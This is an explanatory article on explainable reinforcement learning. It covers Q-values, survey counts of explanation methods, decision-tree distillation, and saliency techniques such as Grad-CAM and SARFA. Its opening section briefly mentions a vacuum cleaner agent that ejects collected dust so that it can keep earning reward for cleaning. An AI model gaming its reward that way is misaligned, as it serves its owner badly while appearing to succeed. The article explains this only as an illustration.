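# Research trends in explainable reinforcement learning: feature importance, expected outcomes and distillation into decision trees

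## What it means to explain a reinforcement learning agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. The agent observes its situation, acts, and receives a numerical score for the result. Over many attempts, it shifts towards actions that bring higher scores. Researchers have used the method to train programs that play Go and video games, control robots and drive cars in simulators. Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL) is research on making these agents' behaviour understandable to people.

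Even the builders of an agent may not know why it acts as it does. When DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, its 37th move in the second game surprised Lee and the commentators. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI* (Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz, 2021) relays a report that the DeepMind researcher David Silver had no insight into the move until he had gone through the program's calculations. That move was a good one, but AlphaGo lost the fourth game. *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents’ Decision-Making* (Towers, 2025) recounts that AlphaGo's internal evaluation gave it a 70% chance of winning that game at move 79 and less than 20% by move 141. An agent can also earn a high score while serving its owner badly. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) mentions a vacuum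 cleaner that ejects the dust it has collected so that it can go on cleaning.

### States, actions, rewards and Q-values

A delivery cart in a warehouse can serve as an invented example of an agent. A *state* is the description of the situation that the agent uses to choose what to do. The cart's state has two features, its battery level (high or low) and its distance from the shelf it must visit (near or far), so there are four possible states. An *action* is something the agent can do, and the cart can either charge or go to the shelf. After each action, the agent enters a new state and receives a *reward*, which is a single number. The task's designer decides what earns reward. For the cart, it might be a positive number for each delivery and a negative one if the battery runs flat on the way.

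A *policy* is the rule by which an agent chooses an action in each state. Some policies always choose the same action in a given state, while others assign each action a probability. The problem is usually modeled as a Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. The state must therefore include anything from the past that still affects future states or rewards.

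The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible over time, which can mean accepting less now. Charging delivers nothing, but it may make later deliveries possible. Most formulations also apply *discounting*: each step of delay multiplies a reward by a number γ between 0 and 1. The discounted total from time *t* onwards, called the return, is

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

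With γ at 0 only the next reward counts. With γ close to 1, distant rewards weigh almost as much as immediate ones.

The *Q-value* of an action is the return the agent expects if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. For a policy π, a state *s* and an action *a*,

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\,\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{k} R_{t+k+1} \;\middle|\; S_t = s,\ A_t = a\right]$$

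The symbol 𝔼 stands for an average over everything that chance might bring, and the part after the vertical bar fixes the starting point. "Expects" has this statistical sense throughout the field and implies nothing about a mind. Here are the cart's Q-values:

| Battery | Shelf | Q-value of charging | Q-value of going to the shelf | What the cart does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Near | 5 | 9 | Goes to the shelf |
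| High | Far | 5 | 7 | Goes to the shelf |
| Low | Near | 6 | 7 | Goes to the shelf |
| Low | Far | 6 | 2 | Charges |

The cart takes the action with the higher value, so it charges only when the battery is low and the shelf is far.

An agent can learn such a table from experience. In Q-learning, a standard method that Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sets out among the basics of the field, the agent corrects one entry after every step:

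$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right)$$

Here *r* is the reward just received, *s′* is the new state, and the learning rate α scales the correction. The bracketed term is the difference between the old estimate and a better informed one, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the best action available in *s′*. Over many updates, the corrections pass value back from a reward to the earlier actions that made it possible. Under certain conditions, and with unlimited steps, the estimates converge to the values of the best possible policy.

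### Why neural networks make policies opaque

*Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (2026) gives a small table of Q-values as a simple example of an interpretable policy, because a user can see why the agent prefers an action by looking at the numbers. This is partly right, but a policy can be fully visible and still leave a "why" unanswered. The last row of the cart's table shows that charging has the higher Q-value, 6 to 2, but not what would go wrong on the way to the shelf. Towers makes the point more generally, arguing that a Q-value encodes what the agent expects of the future in a single number that nobody can interpret.

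In most practical problems, there is no table to inspect because there are too many states to list. Backgammon has around 10²⁰ positions, and quantities such as speed or distance vary continuously. A designer can divide a continuous quantity into steps, but coarse steps lose accuracy and fine ones enlarge the table. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) explains that many methods therefore approximate the Q-values or the policy, most commonly with a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose parameters are adjusted during training. The deep Q-network (Mnih and colleagues, 2015) takes in a state, such as the screen of an Atari game, and computes the Q-values of all actions at once. Unlike a table, it can also estimate Q-values for states the agent has never visited.

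According to *Explainable RL Policies by Distilling to Locally-Specialized Linear Policies* (2025), neural networks lack transparency because their computation is too complex and their parameters have no meaning of their own, since two networks with different parameters can behave in much the same way. Printing out all the parameters would not help, because no single parameter describes a particular action in a particular state, as an entry in the cart's table does.

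### How an agent differs from an image classifier

Much of the research on explaining AI developed around opaque networks that classify images. These classifiers are trained by supervised learning, using inputs paired with correct answers, called labels. Milani and colleagues describe how to apply explanation methods for classifiers to agents, with the state taking the place of the input and the action taking the place of the label. A method that needs only a model's inputs and outputs can then run on an agent with little change. Some other methods need adjusting because they use a training data set, and an agent that learns by trial and error has no natural equivalent.

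Towers cites a 2019 finding by Agogino and colleagues that explanation methods from supervised learning gave "simple insights" into agents but struggled to produce good intuitive explanations. The main reason is that an agent acts to gain later rewards. Its action also helps to determine the next state, whereas a classifier's label for one photograph has no effect on which photograph comes next. Gajcin and Dusparic give the example of an agent on a grid that must pick up a key, carry it to the lock of the same colour and decide whether to cross ice, which carries a small risk of a large penalty. If the agent moves right, the explanation might involve the blue key it picked up some steps ago, the blue lock some steps ahead, or a preference for speed over safety. A heat map of the current grid could highlight the lock without showing that the agent is on its way there.

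Gajcin and Dusparic conclude that explanations of an agent may have to refer to both its past and its future. However, in a true Markov decision process the agent selects its action from the current state alone, so picking up a key can affect a later move only if the state records that the agent holds it. The case for the future is stronger. Training adjusts Q-values to predict later reward, so any explanation of why charging has a Q-value of 6 for a cart has to mention something that happens after charging.

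Explaining an agent's action, unlike explaining why a photo was labelled as containing a cat, involves choosing how far into the future to look. Towers gives the example of a chess move that can be explained in three ways: it captures a rook, it removes a piece that was defending the enemy king, and it helps to set up checkmate. All three explanations can be true, and they differ only in how far ahead they look.

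An agent also has no single correct output, because several actions may lead to acceptable results. Supervised learning provides the right answer during training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the subject, explains that an agent instead receives only a reward after acting, and that this reward may be delayed, sparse, noisy or incomplete. *From Features to Actions* (2026), which deals with AI systems that act through software tools, treats success and failure as properties of the whole trajectory (the sequence of states, actions and observations) rather than of any one decision.

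Explanations of reinforcement learning agents are harder to test than explanations of classifiers. An experimenter can check whether an explanation of a classifier helps people arrive at the known answer, but for an agent the experimenter must first decide what people should learn, such as the agent's next action or its goal. Dazeley and colleagues point out that an agent may pursue sub-goals or switch between objectives, and that people who share a space with it will not automatically know which one it is pursuing.

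### Why does the cart charge?

Suppose a warehouse worker sees a cart recharging when its battery is low and the shelf is far away, and asks why. Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL) offers three kinds of answer.

- **Feature importance:** the low battery and the distance to the shelf both mattered to the choice.
- **Expected outcome:** if it left now the cart would expect to run flat on the way, whereas if it charges first it expects to complete the delivery.
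- **Agent distillation:** the cart follows the rule "if the battery is low and the shelf is far, charge; otherwise go to the shelf".

Feature importance methods score how much each part of the input influenced the agent's action. Expected outcome methods describe the states, rewards or events that the agent expects after the action. Agent distillation trains a simpler, readable model, often a decision tree, to imitate the agent. Towers illustrates a similar contrast for a single chess position, using a board with pieces coloured by importance, a numbered sequence of the moves the agent expects, and a decision tree.

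The answers complement each other, because each leaves out something that another contains. An engineer who suspects that the cart ignores its battery sensor would want the importance scores, but these don't show what danger the cart is avoiding. The rule lets anyone predict what the cart will do in all four states, but it doesn't explain why charging is worthwhile.

### Scope, timing and fidelity

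*Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Puiutta and Veith, 2020), an early survey, sorted methods by scope and by timing, and later authors use both distinctions. A *local* explanation accounts for one decision, while a *global* explanation covers the agent's behaviour as a whole. For example, the cart's rule is global, but the statement that the low battery and the far shelf mattered is local because it concerns one state. Some methods give both kinds of explanation. The survey lists soft decision trees, which have graded rather than yes-or-no branches, under both headings because the whole tree describes the agent's behaviour and the path through it for one state explains one action.

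A *post-hoc* explanation is made after training, for an agent that nobody designed to be readable. An *inherently interpretable policy* is one that the agent learns directly in readable form, such as a set of rules. A decision tree can be either a post-hoc explanation or the policy itself. It is the policy if engineers train the cart's policy as a tree from the beginning. If they instead train a network and then fit a tree to its choices, the network still drives the cart and the tree is a separate model that approximates it. Milani and colleagues stress that people are then reading the approximation rather than the original policy.

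Puiutta and Veith describe the usual objection to building every agent to be readable from the start. The simplicity that makes a model readable also tends to reduce its performance, while a post-hoc method leaves the original model's performance intact. Researchers disagree about how much readable models can do. Towers reports that Lipton has called their interpretability a "myth", since good performance depends on hand-crafted input features, while Rudin holds that such models can solve most problems. The cart's rule is clear because someone chose "battery" and "shelf" as features, and a tree of the same size that branched on the brightness of single pixels would mean little to anyone.

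A post-hoc explanation can also be wrong. *Fidelity* is how closely an explanation or a distilled model matches what the original agent does. Without it, as Milani and colleagues warn, a plausible story may increase people's trust in an agent without giving them any grounds for it. For a distilled model the measurement is simple. *ReShap* (2026), which presents a method for making policies interpretable, builds on a formula from Li and colleagues and takes the share of states in which the readable policy and the original choose the same action:

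$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{\text{number of states where the two actions match}}{\text{number of states tested}}$$

A score of 1 means that the two policies agree on every state tested, and a score of 0 means that they agree on none. The score depends on which states the tester includes. It also treats all mismatches equally, whether the wrong action would briefly delay the cart or leave it stranded.

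A list of important features contains no actions to compare with the agent's, so researchers test it by removing features. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes removing the features that the explanation marks as critical and measuring how far the agent's performance drops. For the same number of features removed, a larger drop means higher fidelity. A tester can also remove the features marked as unimportant and check that performance changes little. A heat map's fidelity score therefore measures lost performance, while a tree's counts matching actions, so the two scores cannot be compared directly.

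Neither measure involves a person, but Puiutta and Veith's own definition of interpretability requires that people without expertise understand the explanation well enough to eventually predict what the model will do. A tree with thousands of branches could match the original agent in every state and still not meet that requirement.

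## How surveys sort the papers and what their counts show

Surveys of explainable reinforcement learning differ on what researchers have studied most. Towers calls feature relevance, another name for feature importance, the most common type of explanation. Puiutta and Veith found that most methods mimic and simplify a complex model, which is closer to distillation. Both could be right, because the field has no agreed system for sorting papers. A decision tree copied from a neural network counts as feature importance in one survey and as a readable policy in another, and there are enough papers on such trees to change which category is largest.

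### How Saulières sorted more than 250 papers

One of the largest reviews, published by Saulières in October 2026, covers more than 250 papers dated up to 2024. Saulières started with the papers discussed in 12 earlier surveys and followed the citations in those papers to find more. A Google Scholar search for "reinforcement learning" with words such as "explainable", "interpretable" and "transparent" added others. Saulières included a paper from this search only if it proposed or used a method for explaining agents, regardless of how often it had been cited.

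Saulières sorts the papers by what a method explains ("What?") and how it provides the explanation ("How?"). A method can explain the agent's whole policy, a particular sequence of its interactions with the environment, or its choice of a single action. For the warehouse cart, the rule about when to charge explains the policy, an account of which moves led to a flat battery yesterday explains a sequence, and the reasons for charging now explain an action.

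| What the method explains | How it explains it | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Policy (176) | Interpretable policy | 88 |
| | – learned directly | 54 |
| | – distilled from an opaque agent | 34 |
| | Human-readable decision problem | 49 |
| | Policy summary | 29 |
| | Visual analysis | 10 |
| Single action (90) | Feature importance | 54 |
| | Expected outcomes | 31 |
| | Both of these together | 4 |
| Sequence (13) | All approaches | 13 |

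Decision trees are the most common form of interpretable policy. They account for 17 of the distilled policies and 10 of those learned directly. The rest are rules, graphs, equations, short programs and hierarchical policies, in which a high-level policy chooses among low-level ones that each handle part of the task.

A human-readable decision problem leaves the policy alone and makes the agent's surroundings easier to understand. A method might replace the pixels of a game screen with named objects, or write the reward function as a tree in which each leaf is an amount of reward. Policy summaries show people a few telling examples of what the agent does. HIGHLIGHTS (Amir and Amir, 2018), for instance, picks out states where the choice of action matters a great deal and shows them with the steps before and after. Milani and colleagues give its measure of a state's importance as the gap between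 the best and the worst Q-value:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

For the cart, the gap is 4 when the battery is high and the shelf is near, and when the battery is low and the shelf is far. The gap is 2 and 1 in the other two states, so a two-state summary would leave them out. Visual analysis covers interfaces and plots for inspecting an agent, most of which are for experts.

Among papers that explain single actions, 54 use feature importance and 31 use expected outcomes. Saliency maps account for 32 of the 54, and most of the others use SHAP or LIME, two general methods for scoring the inputs of any model. Interpretable policies are the largest group in the whole field, with 88 papers. Of these, 54 learn the policy directly and 34 distill it from another agent, so feature importance ties for first only if these two kinds are counted separately.

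### How firm is the tie?

The table counts listings, and a paper can be listed more than once. For example, a master's thesis by Carbone (2020) is listed under both distilled trees and uses of SHAP. The totals for the three targets add up to 279, although Saulières puts the number of papers directly within the field at 238.

The counts also contain small addition errors. The distilled policies, counted by form, add up to 35, but the stated total is 34. The expected outcome rows add up to 32, but the stated total is 31. The feature importance table lists 13 papers using SHAP and 3 using LIME but gives their total as 15. A total of 16 would raise feature importance to 55 and make the action-level figures add up to the stated 90 instead of 89. These errors are too small to affect a lead of 88 to 54, but a difference of one paper could break a tie.

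The purpose of the papers makes a bigger difference to the counts. Saulières includes some work because its form is readable, although its goal was performance or something else other than explainability. This applies to 8 of the 20 papers on hierarchical policies and 4 of the 10 on directly learned trees. Without these 12, the directly learned policies fall from 54 to 42, and feature importance is clearly ahead of them. Interpretable policies as a whole still lead, with 76. Human-readable decision problems lose the most papers, 18 of 49, which leaves 31, the same number as expected outcomes.

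Saulières calls saliency maps "fashionable" and does not try to cover them exhaustively, so the count of 54 for feature importance is probably too low. The count for directly learned policies may also be too low, because Saulières does not attempt an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning and includes only work that seems relevant to explanation. The two categories may therefore differ considerably in size even though the survey lists the same number of papers for each.

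Starting from earlier surveys may also have biased the sample toward papers on readable policies. One of the 12 surveys, Glanois and colleagues (2024), *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, focuses on making the inputs, the model of the environment and the decision-making readable. It is also large. A 2022 version covered 119 studies, compared with 15 in Puiutta and Veith, according to a table of earlier reviews in Bekkemoen (2023), *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)*.

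### A systematic count with a category for distillation

Bekkemoen's systematic review is the one that uses the label "agent distillation" and reports numbers for it. Bekkemoen searched titles and abstracts in five databases for "reinforcement learning" combined with any of a dozen or so terms such as "explainable", "transparent" and "black box". Studies had to be peer-reviewed, be in English, deal with a single agent, and focus on explainability rather than achieve it only as a by-product. Screening produced 136 studies, and following citations backwards and forwards added 53, for a total of 189. Nearly all date from 2017 to the middle of 2022.

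Bekkemoen divides the methods by what they require of the agent. *Interpretable agents* (18 studies) are simple enough to read as they are. Methods with *intrinsic explainability* (61) change the agent, or the model of its environment, before training so that the system can produce its own explanations. *Post hoc* methods (112) leave the agent unchanged. A few studies belong to more than one group.

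This arrangement splits the feature importance studies into two groups. Sixteen build the explanation into the agent, often through an attention module, a part of the network that gives some regions of an image more weight than others. The other 25 are post hoc, meaning they explain an agent that already exists. The total of 41 is the largest for any kind of explanation, and Bekkemoen accordingly calls feature importance the most researched. Agent distillation has 34 studies, all post hoc. Expected outcomes have 17, of which 10 are built in and 7 are post hoc.

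Among post hoc methods alone, distillation leads feature importance by 34 papers to 25. This comparison matters to a company that wants to keep a trained agent without retraining it, because the company can't use methods that change the agent before training. The combined figure of 41 is more relevant to someone designing a new agent.

Bekkemoen and Saulières both count 34 distillation papers, but the match is partly a coincidence. Saulières includes several papers that present graphs grouping an agent's states and showing how it moves between the groups. Bekkemoen puts four of these papers in a separate category, state abstraction. Saulières also covers two more years and includes theses, preprints and studies of several agents acting together.

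The surveys differ more on readable policies learned directly, for which Saulières counts 54 papers and Bekkemoen 18. Much of the gap comes from hierarchical policies, which account for 20 of Saulières's 54 papers. Bekkemoen puts such work under task decomposition, a category of eight studies, and excludes papers not written for explainability.

### Other ways of dividing the field

Puiutta and Veith collected papers from 2010 to 2020 through Google Scholar and reference lists, and sorted them into four groups by scope (local or global) and timing (intrinsic or post-hoc). A saliency map for an existing agent and a list of the rewards the agent expects would fall into the same group, since both explain one decision after training, so the scheme cannot show whether feature importance is more common than expected outcomes. Their finding that most methods mimic a complex model is also hard to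 compare with later counts because it is based on so few papers.

Milani and colleagues based their categories on the parts of reinforcement learning. *Feature importance* explanations show the immediate context of an action. *Learning process and MDP* explanations refer to past training or to parts of the Markov decision process, such as rewards and transitions. *Policy-level* explanations describe long-term behaviour. For the 2022 version of their survey, they started with 92 published papers on single agents with explainability or interpretability as a stated goal, and selected 49 as a representative sample. Their main table lists 46, with 24 under feature importance, 13 under learning process and MDP, and 9 at policy level. Because they chose the sample to illustrate their categories, these numbers are weaker evidence of each category's size than a systematic count would be.

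Other surveys group the papers in ways that cut across the three families:

- Qing and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sort methods by whether they mainly explain the agent's model, the reward, the state or the task. They assign each method to one category according to its main objective, which avoids the double listings found in Saulières.
- *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes explanations at the level of features, states, datasets and models. None of these is named for what the agent expects to happen.
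- Dorsch and Moll (2025), who reviewed literature from 2017 to 2025, separate "constructive" methods, which generate an explicit explanation, from "supportive" ones, which give visual or textual cues and leave the user to infer the reasoning. A heat map would presumably be supportive, whereas a sentence naming the same features would be constructive.

Dorsch and Moll's distinction may be useful to someone designing an interface, but it would separate two explanations that contain the same information. The choice of categories depends on what the surveyor wants readers to find. Saulières wants them to find methods for a given target, while Bekkemoen wants them to find a method that answers their question and suits their agent. Bekkemoen also criticises several earlier schemes for mixing different kinds of things. One puts computer vision, a large research field, on the same level as decision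 trees, a type of model. Another groups distilled agents with policy summaries because both give a global view, although only the distilled agent can explain why the original took a specific action.

### One tree, two categories

Reasonable people can classify Jhunjhunwala's method, which appeared in versions from 2019 and 2020, in different ways. It starts with a trained deep Q-network and builds one tree for each action. Each tree estimates its action's Q-value for a given state. A reader finds the preferred action by following the branches of every tree and comparing the estimates.

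The cart would need two trees, one for charging and one for going to the shelf. With a low battery and a distant shelf, accurate trees would return 6 for charging and 2 for going to the shelf, so the copy would charge, as the original does. The branches may test a weighted combination of several features, such as battery level and distance, instead of one feature at a time.

Milani and colleagues classify distillation into decision trees as feature importance. They treat a readable policy as a way to find out which features were critical to an action, and anyone who follows the branches can see which features the tree tested. Saulières classifies the method as a surrogate model, meaning a readable substitute for an opaque policy. Saulières accepts that such a model also explains single actions, but holds that its main product is the policy and that the explanation of an action is derived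 from it. Bekkemoen also puts the method under agent distillation.

Saulières's reasoning better reflects how the outputs differ. A set of importance scores for the cart might show that battery and distance both mattered, without showing which action they favoured or what the cart would do with a full battery. A decision tree shows both, but it is a copy of the policy, so a user needs to know how closely it matches the original. Grouping trees with heat maps hides that need. Still, Milani and colleagues are right that a tree can reveal which features matter, and a survey organised around users' questions might reasonably list it twice.

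Bewley and Lawry (2021) build a tree that divides the possible states using the agent's actions, the values of the states and how they change over time. Madumal and colleagues (2020) use a causal graph to link actions to their effects on state features. Topin and Veloso (2019) draw a graph of grouped states and the transitions between them. Hayes and Shah (2017) answer questions about a robot's behaviour by filling in sentence templates.

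| Method | Milani and colleagues | Bekkemoen | Saulières |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jhunjhunwala's trees | Feature importance | Agent distillation | Distilled policy |
| Bewley and Lawry's tree | Feature importance | Agent distillation | Human-readable decision problem |
| Madumal and colleagues' causal graph | Learning process and MDP | Agent distillation | Expected outcomes |
| Topin and Veloso's graph | Policy level | State abstraction | Distilled policy |
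| Hayes and Shah's sentences | Feature importance | Intended behaviour and agent behaviour | Human-readable decision problem |

### How the ranking changes

Moving Jhunjhunwala's trees out of feature importance only lowers that category's total in the table by Milani and colleagues from 24 to 23. But the same argument applies to the other two policies they list as converted into a readable form, and to six that agents learned directly. Moving all nine leaves 15 papers under feature importance, just ahead of the 13 under learning process and MDP. Three of those 15 explain actions in natural language, and if they moved too, feature importance would have 12 papers and no longer lead.

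The reverse move has a larger effect, because counting all of Saulières's interpretable policies as feature importance, as Milani and colleagues would, raises that family from 54 listings to 142. The next table applies three rules to each survey. For Bekkemoen, "learned directly" means the 18 interpretable agents.

| Treatment of readable policies | Saulières | Bekkemoen | Milani and colleagues |
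|---|---|---|---|
| Split into two families | Feature importance 54, learned directly 54, distilled 34 | Feature importance 41, distilled 34, learned directly 18 | Feature importance 15, learned directly 6, distilled 3 |
| Kept together | Readable policies 88, feature importance 54 | Readable policies 52, feature importance 41 | Feature importance 15, readable policies 9 |
| Counted as feature importance | Feature importance 142 | Feature importance 93 | Feature importance 24 |

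The surveys' counts are more alike than their published rankings suggest. Under the rule in the last row, feature importance accounts for 51% of Saulières's listings, 49% of Bekkemoen's studies and 52% of the papers in the table by Milani and colleagues. These shares are approximate because a few papers count twice. Although the three surveys selected papers differently, about half the work in each either scores features or makes policies readable. The surveys differ mainly in how they separate these two groups.

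When distilled policies are counted separately from directly learned ones, feature importance outnumbers distillation in all three surveys. The margin is narrowest in Bekkemoen (41 to 34) and widest in Milani and colleagues (15 to 3). The 3 understates distillation, because Milani and colleagues discuss in their text six methods for converting policies but list only three in the table.

Both of the larger surveys list fewer papers on expected outcomes than on distillation, with 31 compared with 34 in Saulières and 17 compared with 34 in Bekkemoen. The narrow gap in Saulières depends on how it classifies six papers that compare what an agent did with an alternative sequence in which it acted differently. Saulières classifies them as explanations of sequences, but Bekkemoen classifies one of them, by van der Waa and colleagues (2018), as an expected outcome method. Adding all six would raise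 expected outcomes in Saulières to 37, above distillation.

Surveys also differ in how they classify reward decomposition, which splits the reward into meaningful parts so that a person can see what each action is likely to gain or lose. Eight of the papers that Saulières lists under expected outcomes use it, but Milani and colleagues place it under learning process and MDP. Bekkemoen reports that Krajna and colleagues (2022) class it with methods that deal with immediate consequences, even though the Q-values it splits up include later rewards. Without those eight papers, expected outcomes would have considerably fewer papers than distillation in Saulières's survey too.

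### What the samples leave out

Every count stops well before the present. Bekkemoen searched only for studies published before July 2022, and Saulières's review has a cutoff of 2024, although it appeared in October 2026. Both surveys therefore omit recent methods for making policies readable, such as ReShap.

Milani and colleagues exclude systems in which several agents learn together, as does Bekkemoen. Saulières includes a few, but only one of the 17 distilled trees is for multiple agents. Requiring authors to state an interest in explainability also excludes work that others may find useful for explanation, as the difference between the counts of 54 and 18 directly learned policies shows.

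These counts largely leave out language models trained by reinforcement learning. Glanois and colleagues mention large language models and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers guide its training, as promising directions for research. Saulières's review has no category devoted to them, and its examples are mostly agents that play video games, move through grid worlds, or control machines and traffic lights.

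## Saliency maps: which parts of an image drive an action

A saliency map is a heat map laid over the image that an agent receives, with the strongest colour on the parts that most influenced the agent's output. Of the 32 papers on such maps in the survey by Saulières, 15 build an attention module into the agent, 10 alter the image and measure the effect, and 7 use gradients. Most of the experiments use Atari games, where the agent receives only the screen and a viewer can recognise the objects on it.

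### Blurring one region at a time

A perturbation method changes part of the image, runs the network again and measures how far the output moves. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, developed a version that several later papers compare with their own. Their agents have two outputs: a raw score for each action, which the network then converts into probabilities, and an estimate of the state's value, meaning the reward still to come. The method scores a position (*i*, *j*) in a frame *I* as follows:

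1. Make a blurred copy *A* of the frame.
2. Mix the two, using a mask *M* that is strongest at (*i*, *j*) and fades with distance, so that only the area around that position is blurry.
3. Give the mixed frame *I′* to the network and record the new action scores.
4. Square the change in each action's score, add up the squares and halve the total.

$$I' = I \odot (1 - M) + A \odot M$$

$$S(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I) - \pi_u(I') \rVert^2$$

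The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and π_u is the list of raw action scores. Replacing these scores with the value estimate gives a second map, which shows what influenced the agent's estimate of its expected future reward. To save time, Greydanus and colleagues scored every fifth pixel in each direction of the 80 by 80 pixel frames and enlarged the resulting map. This took 256 extra runs of the network per frame.

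Covering a region with a grey square is simpler than blurring it, but the square adds a colour and edges that the network may react to. Blurring the ball in Pong, for example, mainly makes its position less certain.

### Following the gradient

Gradient methods calculate the effect of tiny changes instead of trying out larger ones. The gradient of an output with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the output changes as that pixel gets brighter. One forward pass computes the output, and one backward pass computes the gradients for every pixel. This takes much less computation than 256 reruns, but it requires access to the network's internals, whereas a perturbation method needs only inputs and outputs.

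Maps of raw pixel gradients are often hard to read. Greydanus and colleagues suggest this is because the tiny change to the image that changes the output most may not look like anything that could happen in the game.

Grad-CAM, a method from image classification, works at a coarser level. A convolutional network, the usual kind for images, turns a picture into a stack of feature maps, which are grids that record where certain learned patterns occur. Grad-CAM takes the gradient of the chosen action's score with respect to each feature map and averages it over all positions. The average, α, becomes the weight of that feature map in a sum:

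$$L^a = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^a F^k\Big)$$

Here *F*ᵏ is the *k*-th feature map and *a* is the action. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the map keeps only the regions that raise the action's score. The last step enlarges this coarse map to the size of the frame.

*Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games* (2019) adapted Grad-CAM to agents playing three games. The standard formula does not always work well on agents. In *Pre-training with Non-expert Human Demonstration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), it produced maps that the researchers could not interpret, so they removed the negative weights before adding up the feature maps:

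$$L^a = \sum_k \mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha_k^a)\, F^k$$

With this change, patterns that count against an action no longer cancel patterns that count in its favour. The new maps were easier to read, but that is not evidence that they were more accurate. *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning, a Review into Current Methods and Applications* (2022) reports that Joo and Kim (2019) concluded that Grad-CAM maps of Atari agents would help experts more than the general public.

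### Attention built into the agent

*Visual Explanation using Attention Mechanism in Actor-Critic-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds an attention module to each of the agent's two branches, the one that chooses actions and the one that estimates value. In each branch, the module produces a mask *M* with a weight for every position, and the network multiplies its feature map *F* by the mask:

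$$F'(s) = F(s) \cdot M(s)$$

The output layer receives only the product *F′*. Training adjusts the mask together with the rest of the network, because a mask that hides useful information leads to worse play. To explain an action, the researcher draws the mask over the frame, without rerunning the network or computing gradients.

This method cannot explain an agent already trained without the module. A weight close to zero also shows that the later layers received almost nothing from that position, but a high weight shows only that the information got through, and the later layers may not have used it.

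### Scoring objects instead of pixels

A map of pixels can highlight a vague patch that covers several objects. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, therefore score whole objects. Their program finds the objects by comparing small reference pictures with the screen. It then paints over one object in the background colour and runs the network again. The object's score is the resulting fall in the Q-value of the chosen action:

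$$w = Q(s,a) - Q(s_o,a)$$

Here *s*ₒ is the state without the object. A positive score means that the agent expects less reward without the object, as might happen with a pellet in Ms. Pac-Man, and a negative score means that it expects more, as might happen with a dangerous ghost. Greydanus and colleagues use the squared change, which would hide this difference because squares are never negative.

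Iyer and colleagues tested the maps on 40 people. In a matching task, participants watched a five-second clip of Ms. Pac-Man and judged whether three object maps came from it. They were right 61.0% of the time, against 50% for guessing. In a second task, they predicted the agent's next move. Those who saw maps were right 58.0% of the time and those who saw ordinary screenshots 56.5%, but the difference was not significant.

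The results varied somewhat between clips. In one, 75% of the screenshot group expected Pac-Man to turn left for a cherry, while 60% of the map group correctly expected it to continue down towards some pellets. Maps may help most when an agent's priorities differ from a human player's. However, the map group did significantly better on only two of the ten clips, and the screenshot group did better on one.

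### Keeping only what is specific to the chosen action

An object can change the network's output without affecting which action is best. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) gives a chess example in which White's bishop move traps Black's rook and queen. Removing White's queen makes every move look worse, so earlier methods mark it as important, although it plays no part in the trap. Removing a certain black pawn also changes the output, because it makes a different bishop move more attractive, but the pawn is irrelevant to the move played.

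Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), tries to filter out both effects. Some papers cite it under the name of Gupta, who shares first authorship. It starts by converting Q-values into shares that add up to 1, using a function called softmax. For the chosen action *â*, the share is

$$P(s,\hat a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{Q(s,b)}}$$

where *b* runs over all the available actions. The method then removes a feature to get a new state *s′* and calculates how much of its share the chosen action loses:

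$$\Delta p = P(s,\hat a) - P(s',\hat a)$$

If all the Q-values fall by the same amount, the shares stay the same and Δp is zero. To detect effects on other actions, the method leaves out *â*, calculates the shares of the remaining actions before and after the change, and compares them using the Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero when they are identical. It turns this into a similarity *K*, and the final score *S* is the harmonic mean of *K* and Δp, which is low whenever either one is low:

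$$K = \frac{1}{1 + D_{KL}} \qquad\qquad S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

An invented example shows how much the choice of score matters. An agent can go up, go down or stay, with Q-values of 3, 1 and 1, and it goes up because that action has the highest Q-value. The table lists three possible effects of removing an object. The squared change is computed with the Q-values as the network's outputs.

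| Effect of removing the object | New Q-values (up, down, stay) | Half the squared change | Fall in Q-value of "up" | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All actions get worse | 1, −1, −1 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Only "up" gets worse | 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.62 |
| Only the alternatives change | 3, 2, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.15 |

The object in the top row has the highest squared change of the three, even though the agent prefers "up" as strongly as before. Object saliency gives it the same score as the object that makes the agent prefer "up", while SARFA gives it zero. In the bottom row, SARFA's score is low but above zero because the improvement in "down" slightly reduces the share of "up".

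SARFA is designed to filter out objects that raise all the Q-values together, so an agent may still be using an object that scores zero. An engineer who wants to know why an agent rates its position highly would need to see these objects.

### Planted hints and chess puzzles

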